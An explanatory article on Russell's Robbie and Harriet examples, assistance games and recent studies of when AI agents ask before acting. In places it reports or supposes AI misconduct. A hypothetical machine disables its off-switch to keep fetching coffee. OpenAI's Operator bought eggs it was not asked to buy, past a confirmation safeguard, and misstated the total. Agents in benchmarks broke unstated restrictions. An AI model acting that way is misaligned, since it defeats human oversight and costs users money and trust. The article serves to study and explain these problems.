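# Robbie and Harriet in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible: the expensive coffee and the case for robots that defer

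## The book, the robot and the human

Robbie and Harriet are fictional characters, a robot and a human, in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use, according to the author's note in the 2023 reissue of *Human Compatible*. He says he wrote *Human Compatible* to explain why superhuman AI could end human history and how people can prevent that. He wrote it for a general audience but also hoped to get AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. The first six chapters cover intelligence and what could go wrong. The last four propose another way of building AI, and Robbie and Harriet appear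 mainly in chapters 8 and 9.

Robbie works for Harriet, and his duties change from scene to scene. Scott Alexander (2020), in *Book Review*, likens him to a butler from *The Jetsons*. Their initials match H and R, the letters used for the human and the robot in the technical papers behind the book. On pages 189 and 190, Russell invites the reader to take the human as all of humanity and the robot as all machines.

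In chapter 8, Russell keeps the case as simple as possible, with one robot and one human who acts rationally on what she wants. He compares this simplification to the structural engineer's "rigid beam", which does not exist but is useful in calculations as long as real beams bend only a little. He concedes that assuming a rational human is probably a much worse approximation. Chapter 9 covers the problems that arise because real people are numerous, inconsistent and sometimes spiteful.

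### What Russell argues against

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI. People give a machine a fixed objective, which the machine treats as complete and certain, and the machine then finds the actions that best achieve it. This approach predates AI and is also used in other fields. Control engineers, for example, minimize a cost function, and statisticians minimize an expected loss. Russell worries that the method works too well, because people can rarely write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out.

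Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car. If the owner tells it to reach the airport as fast as possible, it drives at 180 miles per hour. When the owner adds that it must respect the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to stay at the limit. The owner can keep adding conditions until the car drives roughly like a skilled human. This is feasible for driving because engineers can find most of the missing conditions in simulators and on test drives, but he sees no equivalent of the test drive for a superintelligent machine whose actions affect the whole world.

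Russell argues that we can't rely on switching a machine off when it misbehaves, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (page 141). Suppose a machine's only objective is to fetch the coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. Nobody has to program an instinct for survival, and the same reasoning applies to a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Russell calls self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching almost any other goal.

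The line predates the book. Russell (2017) used it in his slides for a January 2017 conference, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the book for his *Alignment Newsletter*, calls it perhaps Russell's most famous quote. This coffee example differs from the one later in chapter 8, in which Harriet sends Robbie for a cup and he has to work out what she means by the request. The machine on page 141 is flawed because it has no Harriet to consider.

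The logician Moshe Vardi proposed forbidding the machine to disable its switch, by giving it the goal "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". Russell replies that a machine could obey the letter of that goal and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such prohibitions to tax law, where people with enough intelligence and a strong enough incentive keep finding loopholes. He concludes that it is better to build a machine that wants to defer.

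The coffee argument assumes that the machine understands it has an off-switch and that it pursues its objective consistently. Russell qualifies the second assumption. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, picks its moves more or less at random once it calculates that its opponent has a guaranteed win, so even "AlphaGo wants to win" is an oversimplification. He writes that discussions that begin by supposing a robot has some purpose are good for intuition but cannot lead to theorems about real machines. The coffee line therefore describes what a fixed objective would give a capable machine reason to do, but it does not establish that a particular machine would do it.

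### Three principles

In place of the standard model Russell proposes three principles, which he sets out on page 173:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences.
2. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

He means the principles as a guide for researchers and developers, and says they are not laws for machines to follow, of the kind found in science fiction. Under the first principle, the machine does not value its own survival for its own sake, though it might still protect itself from damage, for instance because its owner would be unhappy about the repair bill. The second principle is meant to remove the machine's motive for disabling its off switch. A machine that is sure of its objective learns nothing from a person who shouts at it to stop, but for one that is unsure, the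 shout is evidence that it is about to do something the person does not want, which it is trying to avoid.

Uncertainty alone would not achieve this. Russell (2022) grants in *If We Succeed* that a machine with no prospect of learning more could pursue the average of all the objectives it considers possible, which would put it back in the standard model with a fixed goal. The equivalence fails when the machine can get more evidence, because asking or waiting before acting can then be worthwhile. Under the third principle, that evidence comes from human behavior, which Russell interprets broadly in the same essay to include inaction, commands, permissions and even the objects people make. In the book, he gives the example of a visitor from another planet who looks into an empty house and could guess from the vases in the middle of the tables that the owners do not want them to fall and break.

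"Preferences" is also a broad term here. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to count as a virtual experience, and then saying which life is better, or that neither is. A person's preferences are whatever determines that choice, so they cover everything the person might care about, however far in the future. He avoids the word "values" because it suggests morality, and he wants a term that covers pizza as well as the survival of the human race. He proposes that the machine model each person separately, rather than have one approved set of preferences installed.

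The films are impossible to make, but Russell uses them because everyday choices are a poor definition of what somebody wants. A school leaver choosing between "librarian" and "coal miner" knows little about either life, so her choice is only indirect evidence of which one she would prefer if she could see both in full. Robbie has to infer Harriet's preferences from evidence of this kind.

### The airline seat

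In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine learns behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the behavior, looking for the reward function that would explain it. Russell dates his interest in the method to 1997, when he and two Berkeley colleagues wanted to train simulated insects to move like real ones and realized that they did not know what the real ones were optimizing.

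On page 192 Russell illustrates the idea with Robbie and Harriet. Robbie wants to know how much Harriet prefers aisle seats to window seats, and at first he is quite uncertain. The airline gives her a window seat, and she accepts it without checking the seat map for a free aisle seat. Robbie reasons that she probably noticed it was a window seat and probably wasn't in a hurry, so she would have checked if she had cared much about the aisle. He now thinks it considerably more likely that she is roughly indifferent or even prefers the window.

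Russell gives no figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Robbie's prior, the probabilities he starts with, gives one third to each of three possibilities: Harriet strongly prefers the aisle, she does not mind, or she prefers the window. Suppose he also thinks she would accept the window seat unchecked 10 percent of the time if she strongly prefers the aisle, 60 percent if she does not mind and 80 percent if she prefers the window. When Harriet accepts, he multiplies each prior by the matching percentage and rescales the results so they add up to one. The probability that she strongly prefers the aisle falls from 33 percent to about 7 percent. The probability that she does not mind rises to 40 percent, and the probability that she prefers the window rises to about 53 percent.

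All of this depends on Robbie's assumptions about how preferences turn into actions. If Harriet had been running for a taxi, she might have accepted any seat, and Robbie would have learned almost nothing from her choice. A robot that overlooked the taxi would still draw a confident conclusion from it. Shah thinks a complete and correct model of how behavior relates to preferences sounds extremely hard to build, though he finds it plausible that people could correct its mistakes as they came up.

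The inverse method has worked in practice. Russell's colleague Pieter Abbeel used it to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Copying an expert pilot's control movements failed, because conditions are never quite the same twice. Instead, the algorithm learned what path the pilot was trying to fly, then flew it better than the pilot, whose reactions were slower.

### Wanting coffee for somebody else

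The helicopter adopted the pilot's goal as its own, which is what one wants from a helicopter but not from a household robot. Russell says on pages 192 and 193 that a robot watching his morning routine should learn that he sometimes wants coffee, but should not learn to want coffee itself. A robot that made this mistake would have understood him correctly but would still be no help, because it would be trying to get coffee for itself.

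The simple fix is for the robot to attach the preference to the person it has observed. Shah explains that this is mathematically possible because the reward function scores a world that includes both the human and the robot, so it can reward states in which the human drinks coffee and not those in which the robot does. Keeping the human's preferences separate from the robot's also answers the worry that machines will pick up bad habits from the people they study. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's university education. A machine that observes him should learn how much he wants his children to succeed, which gives it no reason to take bribes itself, and should look for ways to help that leave other people no worse off.

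Inverse reinforcement learning has a second limitation, which is harder to remove. The method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But a surgeon teaching a robot would explain what she was doing and point out mistakes to avoid. These actions would make no sense if nobody were watching, so an algorithm that assumes nobody is watching cannot interpret them.

Russell therefore replaces the single decision-maker with two, in a model called an assistance game. A human acts on their preferences, and a robot tries to satisfy those preferences without knowing what they are. Both players receive the same payoff, the human's, which in the basic version only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over the possible payoffs and updates it as the two interact. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse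 reinforcement learning. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares it to the economist's problem of getting an employee to serve an employer, except that the robot has no interests of its own.

Because each player's best action depends on the other's, solving the game can produce behavior that a programmer would otherwise have to write by hand. Russell's 2017 slides list two examples: the robot has an incentive to ask questions before it acts, and the human has an incentive to teach.

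### Later versions and the main scenes

Russell has continued to present these ideas, often without the characters. His slides for a September 2020 talk set out the coffee argument as the robot's chain of thoughts, ending with a Taser. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021, *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer*). The programme description for one lecture, BBC Radio 4's *AI: A Future for Humans*, covers the three principles and the machine's willingness to let people switch it off. *If We Succeed* and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* both define assistance games but refer only to "the human" and "the robot".

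In the book itself, these are the main scenes with Robbie and Harriet:

| Scene | Pages | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Airline seat | 192 | An ordinary choice is evidence of what a person prefers. |
| Paperclips and staples | 194–196 | Harriet can use a small choice to tell Robbie what she wants. |
| Hotel booking | 197–199 | A robot that is unsure of Harriet's preferences gains by letting her stop it. |
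| Coffee errand | 203–205 | A request also reveals what the speaker believes about distance and price. |
| Robbie Mark II | 209 | A robot that designs its successor should pass on its uncertainty. |
| Delayed plane | 215 | A robot loyal only to its owner may harm other people. |
| Everest | 218–219 | Harriet wants to climb the mountain, so carrying her to the top would not help. |
| Somalia | 226–227 | A robot that serves everyone equally may abandon its buyer. |
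| Durian fruit | 237–238 | Harriet can be unsure, or wrong, about what she likes. |

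## The coffee errand: what a request tells a robot

Harriet has stopped at a gas station in the middle of the desert and sends Robbie to fetch her a cup of coffee. The gas station has none, so Robbie sets off at three miles per hour for the nearest town, two hundred miles away. He returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of the coffee. Meanwhile, the station's owner has kept Harriet well supplied with iced tea and Coca-Cola.

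Russell tells this story on pages 203 and 204 to show how a robot built on the standard model would treat an order. The order becomes the robot's goal, and any sequence of actions that ends with Harriet having a cup of coffee counts as a solution. The robot would typically also rank solutions, perhaps by time, distance, cost and the quality of the coffee. The ranking makes Robbie prefer the nearest town to one farther away, but it doesn't help Harriet because it includes only ways of getting coffee, not the option of coming back without any.

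A human assistant would not take Harriet so literally, and Russell thinks a well-designed robot would not either. If that robot finds that the nearest coffee is two hundred miles away or costs $22, it might reasonably tell Harriet instead of fetching it. Russell sees her command as information about her preferences, given to get Robbie to do something, rather than as a goal he must achieve no matter what. This fits the principle that human behavior is the evidence for what people want, though Robbie still has to work out what the command reveals about Harriet's preferences.

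### What Harriet means

On one reading, Harriet's request means only that she would rather have coffee than go without, as long as nothing else changes. Russell takes this reading from a 1991 paper by Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle, who built on earlier work by the philosopher Georg von Wright. If Robbie can get coffee without changing anything else, he should do so, even if he knows nothing about Harriet's other preferences. Russell likes this reading because it shows that machines can be useful even though they will always be unsure about some of what people want.

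But getting coffee nearly always changes something else. Robbie has to spend money, and on this reading he can't tell whether Harriet would rather have the coffee or the money. Taken strictly, it gives him no reason to buy even a $2 cup at the counter, whereas he would cross the desert for coffee if he took the request literally.

Russell's preferred reading comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers convey beyond their literal words. It owes much to H. Paul Grice, a Berkeley philosopher who proposed maxims for inferring this extra meaning. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist says he is out of petrol and a passerby replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passerby hasn't said the garage is open, but his reply would be pointless if he thought it was closed, so the motorist can infer that he thinks it is open.

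Robbie can likewise infer from Harriet's request that she wants coffee and believes she can get it nearby at a price she is willing to pay. It would make no sense for her to ask if she believed there was none nearby or that it was exorbitantly expensive. If he finds some at a price she could reasonably have expected, he can buy it.

Robbie has inferred one of Harriet's beliefs, and it may be false. When he finds that coffee costs $22, he learns that she was probably mistaken about the price when she asked for it, so her request is a poor guide to what she wants now. She might still want the coffee, so he shouldn't simply drop the errand, but he can tell her the price. If she had said she didn't care what it cost, the price would be no reason to go back to her before buying it.

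In an interview summarized in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that people in conversation are always trying to work out why somebody is saying something, often without noticing.

Robbie's inference can also go beyond price and distance. Russell suggests that Harriet may not want coffee in particular. Perhaps she needs perking up and asked for coffee only because she wrongly thought the gas station had some. Tea, Coca-Cola or even an energy drink would then do just as well, and Robbie could buy one without leaving the gas station. But he could be wrong, and Harriet might be annoyed to get an energy drink she never asked for. If he tells her that there is no coffee but there is iced tea, he avoids both a needless search for coffee and an unwanted drink.

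Russell doubts that anyone could write rules for all such cases. Scripts might cover a few common ones, but he thinks flexible behavior can come only from Harriet and Robbie solving the assistance game they are in.

### Carrying Harriet up Everest

On page 218 Russell gives another case in which a robot could do what someone asked and still fail her. Harriet wants to climb Everest. If Robbie considered only the end result, he might carry her to the summit. She would very probably object, because he would have deprived her of the challenge and the exultation of succeeding by her own efforts. A properly designed Robbie would count all her experiences among the consequences of his actions. He might check her training and equipment and stay available in case of an accident, but he might also have to accept her right to take an appreciable risk of dying.

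The Everest case is harder for Robbie than the coffee errand. In the desert, he can tell something is wrong when the coffee is surprisingly expensive or far away. On Everest nothing surprises him, since the summit is where Harriet expected it to be and he can easily carry her there. He has to know beforehand that people who climb mountains usually care about the climbing.

In a note on page 314, Russell makes the general point that a person may prefer outcome A to outcome B and still prefer B to getting A with a machine's help. Harriet might rather climb a mountain on her own and turn back halfway than have Robbie carry her to the summit. Russell writes that in such cases the machine should decide not to help, unless perhaps it can help without the person ever being able to detect it. He adds that people may also have preferences about undetectable help.

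### When a question is worth the trouble

Robbie could avoid many of these mistakes by asking Harriet about everything, but her time is valuable, so Russell adds a penalty for asking her questions (page 199). The higher the penalty, the more uncertain Robbie has to be before he bothers her. Russell remarks that if Harriet is really grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised when Robbie occasionally does things she doesn't like.

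Russell does not work this out for the coffee errand, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose Robbie thinks the coffee could be worth anything from $0 to $30 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. A question costs her $0.50 worth of trouble, and she answers it correctly. At a price of *p* dollars, Robbie can do one of the following:

- **Buy without asking.** The coffee is worth $15 to Harriet on average, so this is worth 15 − *p*.
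- **Give up.** This is worth 0.
- **Ask.** Harriet says yes only if the coffee is worth more than *p* to her. The probability of that is (30 − *p*)/30, and she then gains (30 − *p*)/2 on average. Multiplying the two and subtracting the cost of the question gives (30 − *p*)²/60 − 0.50.

| Price | Buy | Give up | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $11.00 | $0 | $10.77 | Buy |
| $10 | $5.00 | $0 | $6.17 | Ask |
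| $15 | $0 | $0 | $3.25 | Ask |
| $22 | −$7.00 | $0 | $0.57 | Ask |
| $26 | −$11.00 | $0 | −$0.23 | Give up |

At $4, there is a 13 percent chance that the coffee is worth less to Harriet than it costs, and in those cases she would lose $2 on average. Asking her first would save her about $0.27 on average but cost $0.50, so Robbie buys the coffee without asking. At $22, buying it without asking would lose her money on average, but there is a 27 percent chance that she wants it even at that price, so asking is slightly better than giving up.

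Asking is Robbie's best choice when the coffee costs between about $5.48 and $24.52. If a question cost Harriet $2, the range would shrink to about $10.95 to $19.05, and Robbie would give up on the $22 coffee without asking her. At $3.75 or more per question, asking would never be the best choice. If questions were free, asking would never be worse than buying or giving up. Russell proves a similar general result for the hotel booking.

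The example so far leaves out what Harriet's request implies, the kind of inference Grice studied. She would not have asked for coffee unless it was worth at least what she expected to pay. Suppose Robbie knows that she expected to pay $4. He can then rule out every value below $4, and asking her whether to buy at that price would be a waste because he already knows she would say yes. If the coffee costs $22, the value of asking rises from $0.57 to about $0.73, because she would say yes in a larger share of the remaining possibilities.

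### Whether current agents check back

AI agents now run errands like Robbie's on the web. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which it later merged into ChatGPT. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it as an agent that could use its own browser to perform tasks. Within weeks of the launch, Operator bought a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist who had not asked it to buy any.

The columnist describes the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ..." and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order. It switched to Instacart and, while he was away from his computer, bought eggs priced at $13.19. Delivery, service, bag and priority fees, plus a tip,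 brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total to him as $19.68.

OpenAI required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told the Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI promised to make the confirmation requirements stricter and to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

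Operator's mistake was more basic than Robbie's, because Harriet did at least ask for coffee, whereas the columnist had asked only for a search. Operator could stop and ask, and it paused so often for passwords and other information that the columnist called this one of its biggest limitations. But it could use his saved card without his help. An agent that stops only when it gets stuck won't stop before actions that it can easily take but shouldn't.

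One purchase by an early product is weak evidence about agents in general. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested 16 language models on delegated purchases of clothing and hotel rooms. They started from an attractive offer and changed one thing at a time, such as the price, the return policy or how much detail the product page gave about something the shopper cared about. Fifteen people played the shopper across 270 cases and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically.

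Each shopper had a stated spending limit. Under the more permissive instructions, the models went ahead with 91 to 99 percent of otherwise attractive offers, whether the price was 12 or 90 percent of the limit. When the price rose to 120 percent of the limit, they went ahead in only 0.4 percent of cases. In the coffee example, Robbie should ask across a wide range of prices, but these models mostly went straight from buying to not buying. Under more cautious instructions, they did hold back as the price neared the limit.

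When Shimizu and colleagues gave the models a standard instruction to shop on the user's behalf, the models chose to confirm with the user in 4 percent of cases, while human participants chose to confirm in about half. Even for the most attractive offers, with a good match, a normal price and free returns, 37 of the 63 human answers were against an automatic purchase. The models often went ahead even when they had marked the product information as missing or conflicting.

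These results partly reflect the instructions, which said that the user did not want to hear from the agent unless necessary. Robbie would likewise have more reason not to ask if he knew that Harriet disliked interruptions. Every case also included a spending limit, so the study does not show what the models would do about a $22 coffee if nobody had mentioned a price.

The participants often disagreed about when an agent should ask, but much of the disagreement was predictable. Given 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple statistical model could predict with a median accuracy of 79 percent whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. It was more accurate than the best combination of AI model and instructions chosen for each person. This result supports Russell's view that a machine should learn about people individually, including how much each of them wants to be consulted.

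Agents also tend not to ask for clarification in other kinds of work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, background information or restrictions either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). Agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses and in 26.6 percent in the fourth.

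The agents' results depended heavily on what information was missing. When the tasks left out the goal, agents completed only 14 percent of them, compared with 77 percent of the full versions. When the tasks left out the restrictions, agents still completed 78 percent but broke the unstated restrictions in about 95 percent of runs. Robbie is in the same position when Harriet doesn't mention a price limit, though it is somewhat harsh to fault an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it. Huang and colleagues estimated that if somebody had answered the questions the agents did ask, success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent for missing goals, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent for missing restrictions.

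AI models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information, in which the model had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50 percent of the way through. On an errand like Robbie's, that could mean asking about the distance when he is already far into the desert.

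In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) argue that telling a model to ask more is not enough. In their question-answering experiments, models that were only prompted either asked for clarification every time or asked questions too vague to be useful. Training a model with two rewards worked better. One reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the original question was ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar score for agents that use tools, based on how far a reply shifts the model's beliefs toward the user's true goal.

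This is close to how Robbie learns about Harriet, but he would also weigh what is at stake. Asking which of two equally good cups she prefers might remove a lot of uncertainty but hardly improve the outcome. Asking about a $22 price can be worthwhile even when he is fairly sure she will say no.

### What developers write about requests

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it intends its models to behave. When instructions conflict, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of those with higher authority. When instructions are incomplete, a model working as an agent should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. It should keep its actions in proportion to the objective, prefer reversible ones and avoid bad surprises, but balance this against finishing the task quickly and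 well. By that standard, a four-hundred-mile round trip is out of proportion to a cup of coffee. OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target and that its models do not yet fully live up to it.

Anthropic addresses the same problem for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which warns against reading requests too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. On long tasks, the constitution treats waiting for a human as a real drawback, which Claude should try to reduce by, for example, making choices that people can reverse. It also says a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Robbie makes the same trade-off when he buys the $4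 coffee and asks about the $22 one.

The Model Spec gives the machine a different aim from Russell's first principle. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model following the Model Spec would check with Harriet because its guidance called for it, whereas Robbie checks because he expects her answer to lead to something she likes better.

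## The paperclip and hotel games: why uncertainty leads to deference

On the coffee errand, Robbie could use what people usually mean by a request. In two other scenes from chapter 8, Russell simplifies the problem enough to solve it exactly. In the first, Harriet and Robbie make office supplies without speaking. In the second, Robbie can book her a hotel room immediately or give her a chance to veto the booking first.

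### The paperclip game

Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *p* dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − *p*. Harriet knows *p*, while Robbie starts by thinking every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both want the whole pile to be worth as much as possible to Harriet.

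Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10, because one of each is worth only $1.00. But Robbie is watching, and what he makes will matter far more than her two items. Her best choice depends on how he will interpret it, and his interpretation depends on how he thinks she chooses. Russell resolves this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

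In an endnote he finds one by improving each player's strategy in turn. He first supposes that Harriet chooses as if she were alone, making two of whichever item she prefers. If Robbie sees two staples, he infers that a staple is worth between 50 cents and $1 to her, or 75 cents on average, so he makes 90 staples. He likewise responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each. Harriet can now choose again, knowing how he will respond:

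| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Value of the pile | Value if *p* is 45 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *p*) | $50.60 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92*p* | $41.40 |

Making two staples and making one of each are equally good when 92(1 − *p*) = 51, which gives *p* = 41/92, or about 44.6 cents. Below that, Harriet should make two staples. By the same calculation, she should make two paperclips above 55.4 cents and one of each in between. Robbie's best responses to this new strategy are the same as before, so neither of them has a reason to change.

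When a paperclip is worth 45 cents to Harriet, she gives up 10 cents on her own items to get Robbie to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 cents more to her than 90 staples. Making one of each now signals that she values the two about equally, though nobody had to program this code into either of them.

Russell says that Robbie never learns Harriet's preferences exactly but acts just as he would if he did. This is true except in two narrow ranges of *p*. If Robbie knew *p*, he would switch from making 90 staples to making 50 of each item at 44.44 cents, where 90(1 − *p*) = 50, but Harriet does not change her signal until 44.57 cents. If *p* is 44.5 cents, Robbie makes 90 staples, although 50 of each would be worth 5 cents more. Harriet could prevent this by making one of each, but her own items would then be worth 11 cents less. The same mismatch occurs between 55.43 and 55.56 cents.

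Averaged over all values of *p*, the pile is worth $69.27. It would be worth $69.28 if Robbie knew *p* from the start, $69.00 if Harriet chose as if she were alone, and $51.50 if Robbie ignored her choice. Most of the benefit comes from Robbie taking Harriet's choice into account, and her teaching adds only 27 cents.

The reverse of this code is also an equilibrium, although Russell writes that the game has only one. Harriet could make two paperclips to ask for 90 staples, and two staples to ask for 90 paperclips. If Harriet and Robbie each expected the other to use that code, neither would gain by changing alone, although the pile would be worth about $1 less on average. Russell's procedure leads to the more natural code because it starts from what Harriet would do by herself. Since there is more than one equilibrium, Harriet and Robbie need to expect the same code, which the definition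 of equilibrium does not guarantee.

### Teaching and being understood

The game and its numbers come from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced assistance games. The paper uses the game to prove that acting as an expert would is not always the best way to teach. It also reports simulations in which a human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to find its own way to the places the human valued. An expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while a demonstration designed for teaching visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations.

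Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution assumes both players will follow an agreed strategy, which nobody can program a person to do. In the paperclip game this hardly matters, because Robbie's best responses are the same whether or not Harriet is teaching.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example where it matters much more. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the human knows which. Her next block has to go at the side if she wants the first shape, but can go at the side or on top if she wants the second. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she wants the first shape, and she then puts her block at the side.

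A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone will raise its estimate only to 33 percent, because she might easily have made the same move for the second shape. It will then complete the second shape, and she could not have stopped it by placing that block differently. A robot that expects her to signal will conclude that she wants the first shape, because if she had wanted the second, she would have put the block on top to leave no doubt. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves games in which each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signaling. The paperclip game is not one of these, since Harriet sometimes pays 10 cents to send her signal.

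### Larger assistance games

Realistic assistance games are much harder to solve because the robot has to track the probability of each possible set of preferences and plan for how everything it might see would change those probabilities. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human knows her own preferences. Even so, researchers still mostly worked with about ten possible goals or fewer.

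In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, moved to a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The assistant can also place and break blocks, and has to work out from the person's actions what the house should look like. Both players gain a point for each correct action and lose a point for each incorrect one.

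A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

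Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search possible sequences of moves, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. The team trained it with a simulated human, which they built from recordings of five people and a planning algorithm.

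They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One had learned to predict what a human builder would do. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They tested all three in simulation on houses that had not appeared in training. Sixteen people then each built a house four times, once alone and once each with the fine-tuned assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert, and rated how helpful each assistant was.

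| Assistant | Share of the house it built (simulation) | Actions the simulated human needed | Rating by participants (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others itself. This is a modest form of deference, but the game had no off-switch, so the study did not test whether the assistant would let people stop it. The study also did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies commonly use to train chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this method is difficult to apply to single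 moves in Minecraft because it is hard to say whether one step to the left was helpful.

They suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user whose task the assistant has to discover. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes such training, using goals taken from real chat conversations, but real users may not react as the simulated ones do. Robots have also become better at helping people whose goals they haven't been told. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a robot that people steered by remote control inferred their goals more accurately than an earlier system, though it did not solve a full assistance game.

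Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied games that repeat many times, with preferences that may change from round to round. Their algorithms guarantee the players a long-run average of at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case limit, so particular games may go much better. But the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which would be hard for someone like Harriet.

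### The hotel game

Robbie is now Harriet's personal assistant and is thinking of booking her into an expensive hotel. He does not know how much she would like it at that price. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. He has three options:

- **Book it now.** The average value is +10.
- **Drop the plan,** which Russell describes as Robbie switching himself off. This is worth 0.
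- **Explain the plan and wait.** Harriet can let him go ahead or switch him off. There is a 60 percent chance that the booking would be good for her, in which case she lets him go ahead and it is worth 30 on average. There is a 40 percent chance that it would be bad, in which case she switches him off and the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Robbie does best by waiting, even though he thinks the booking is probably a good idea. The extra 8 points are the value of information, which is the improvement he expects from learning something before the decision is made. Here, he learns from Harriet's decision whether the booking is good or bad for her.

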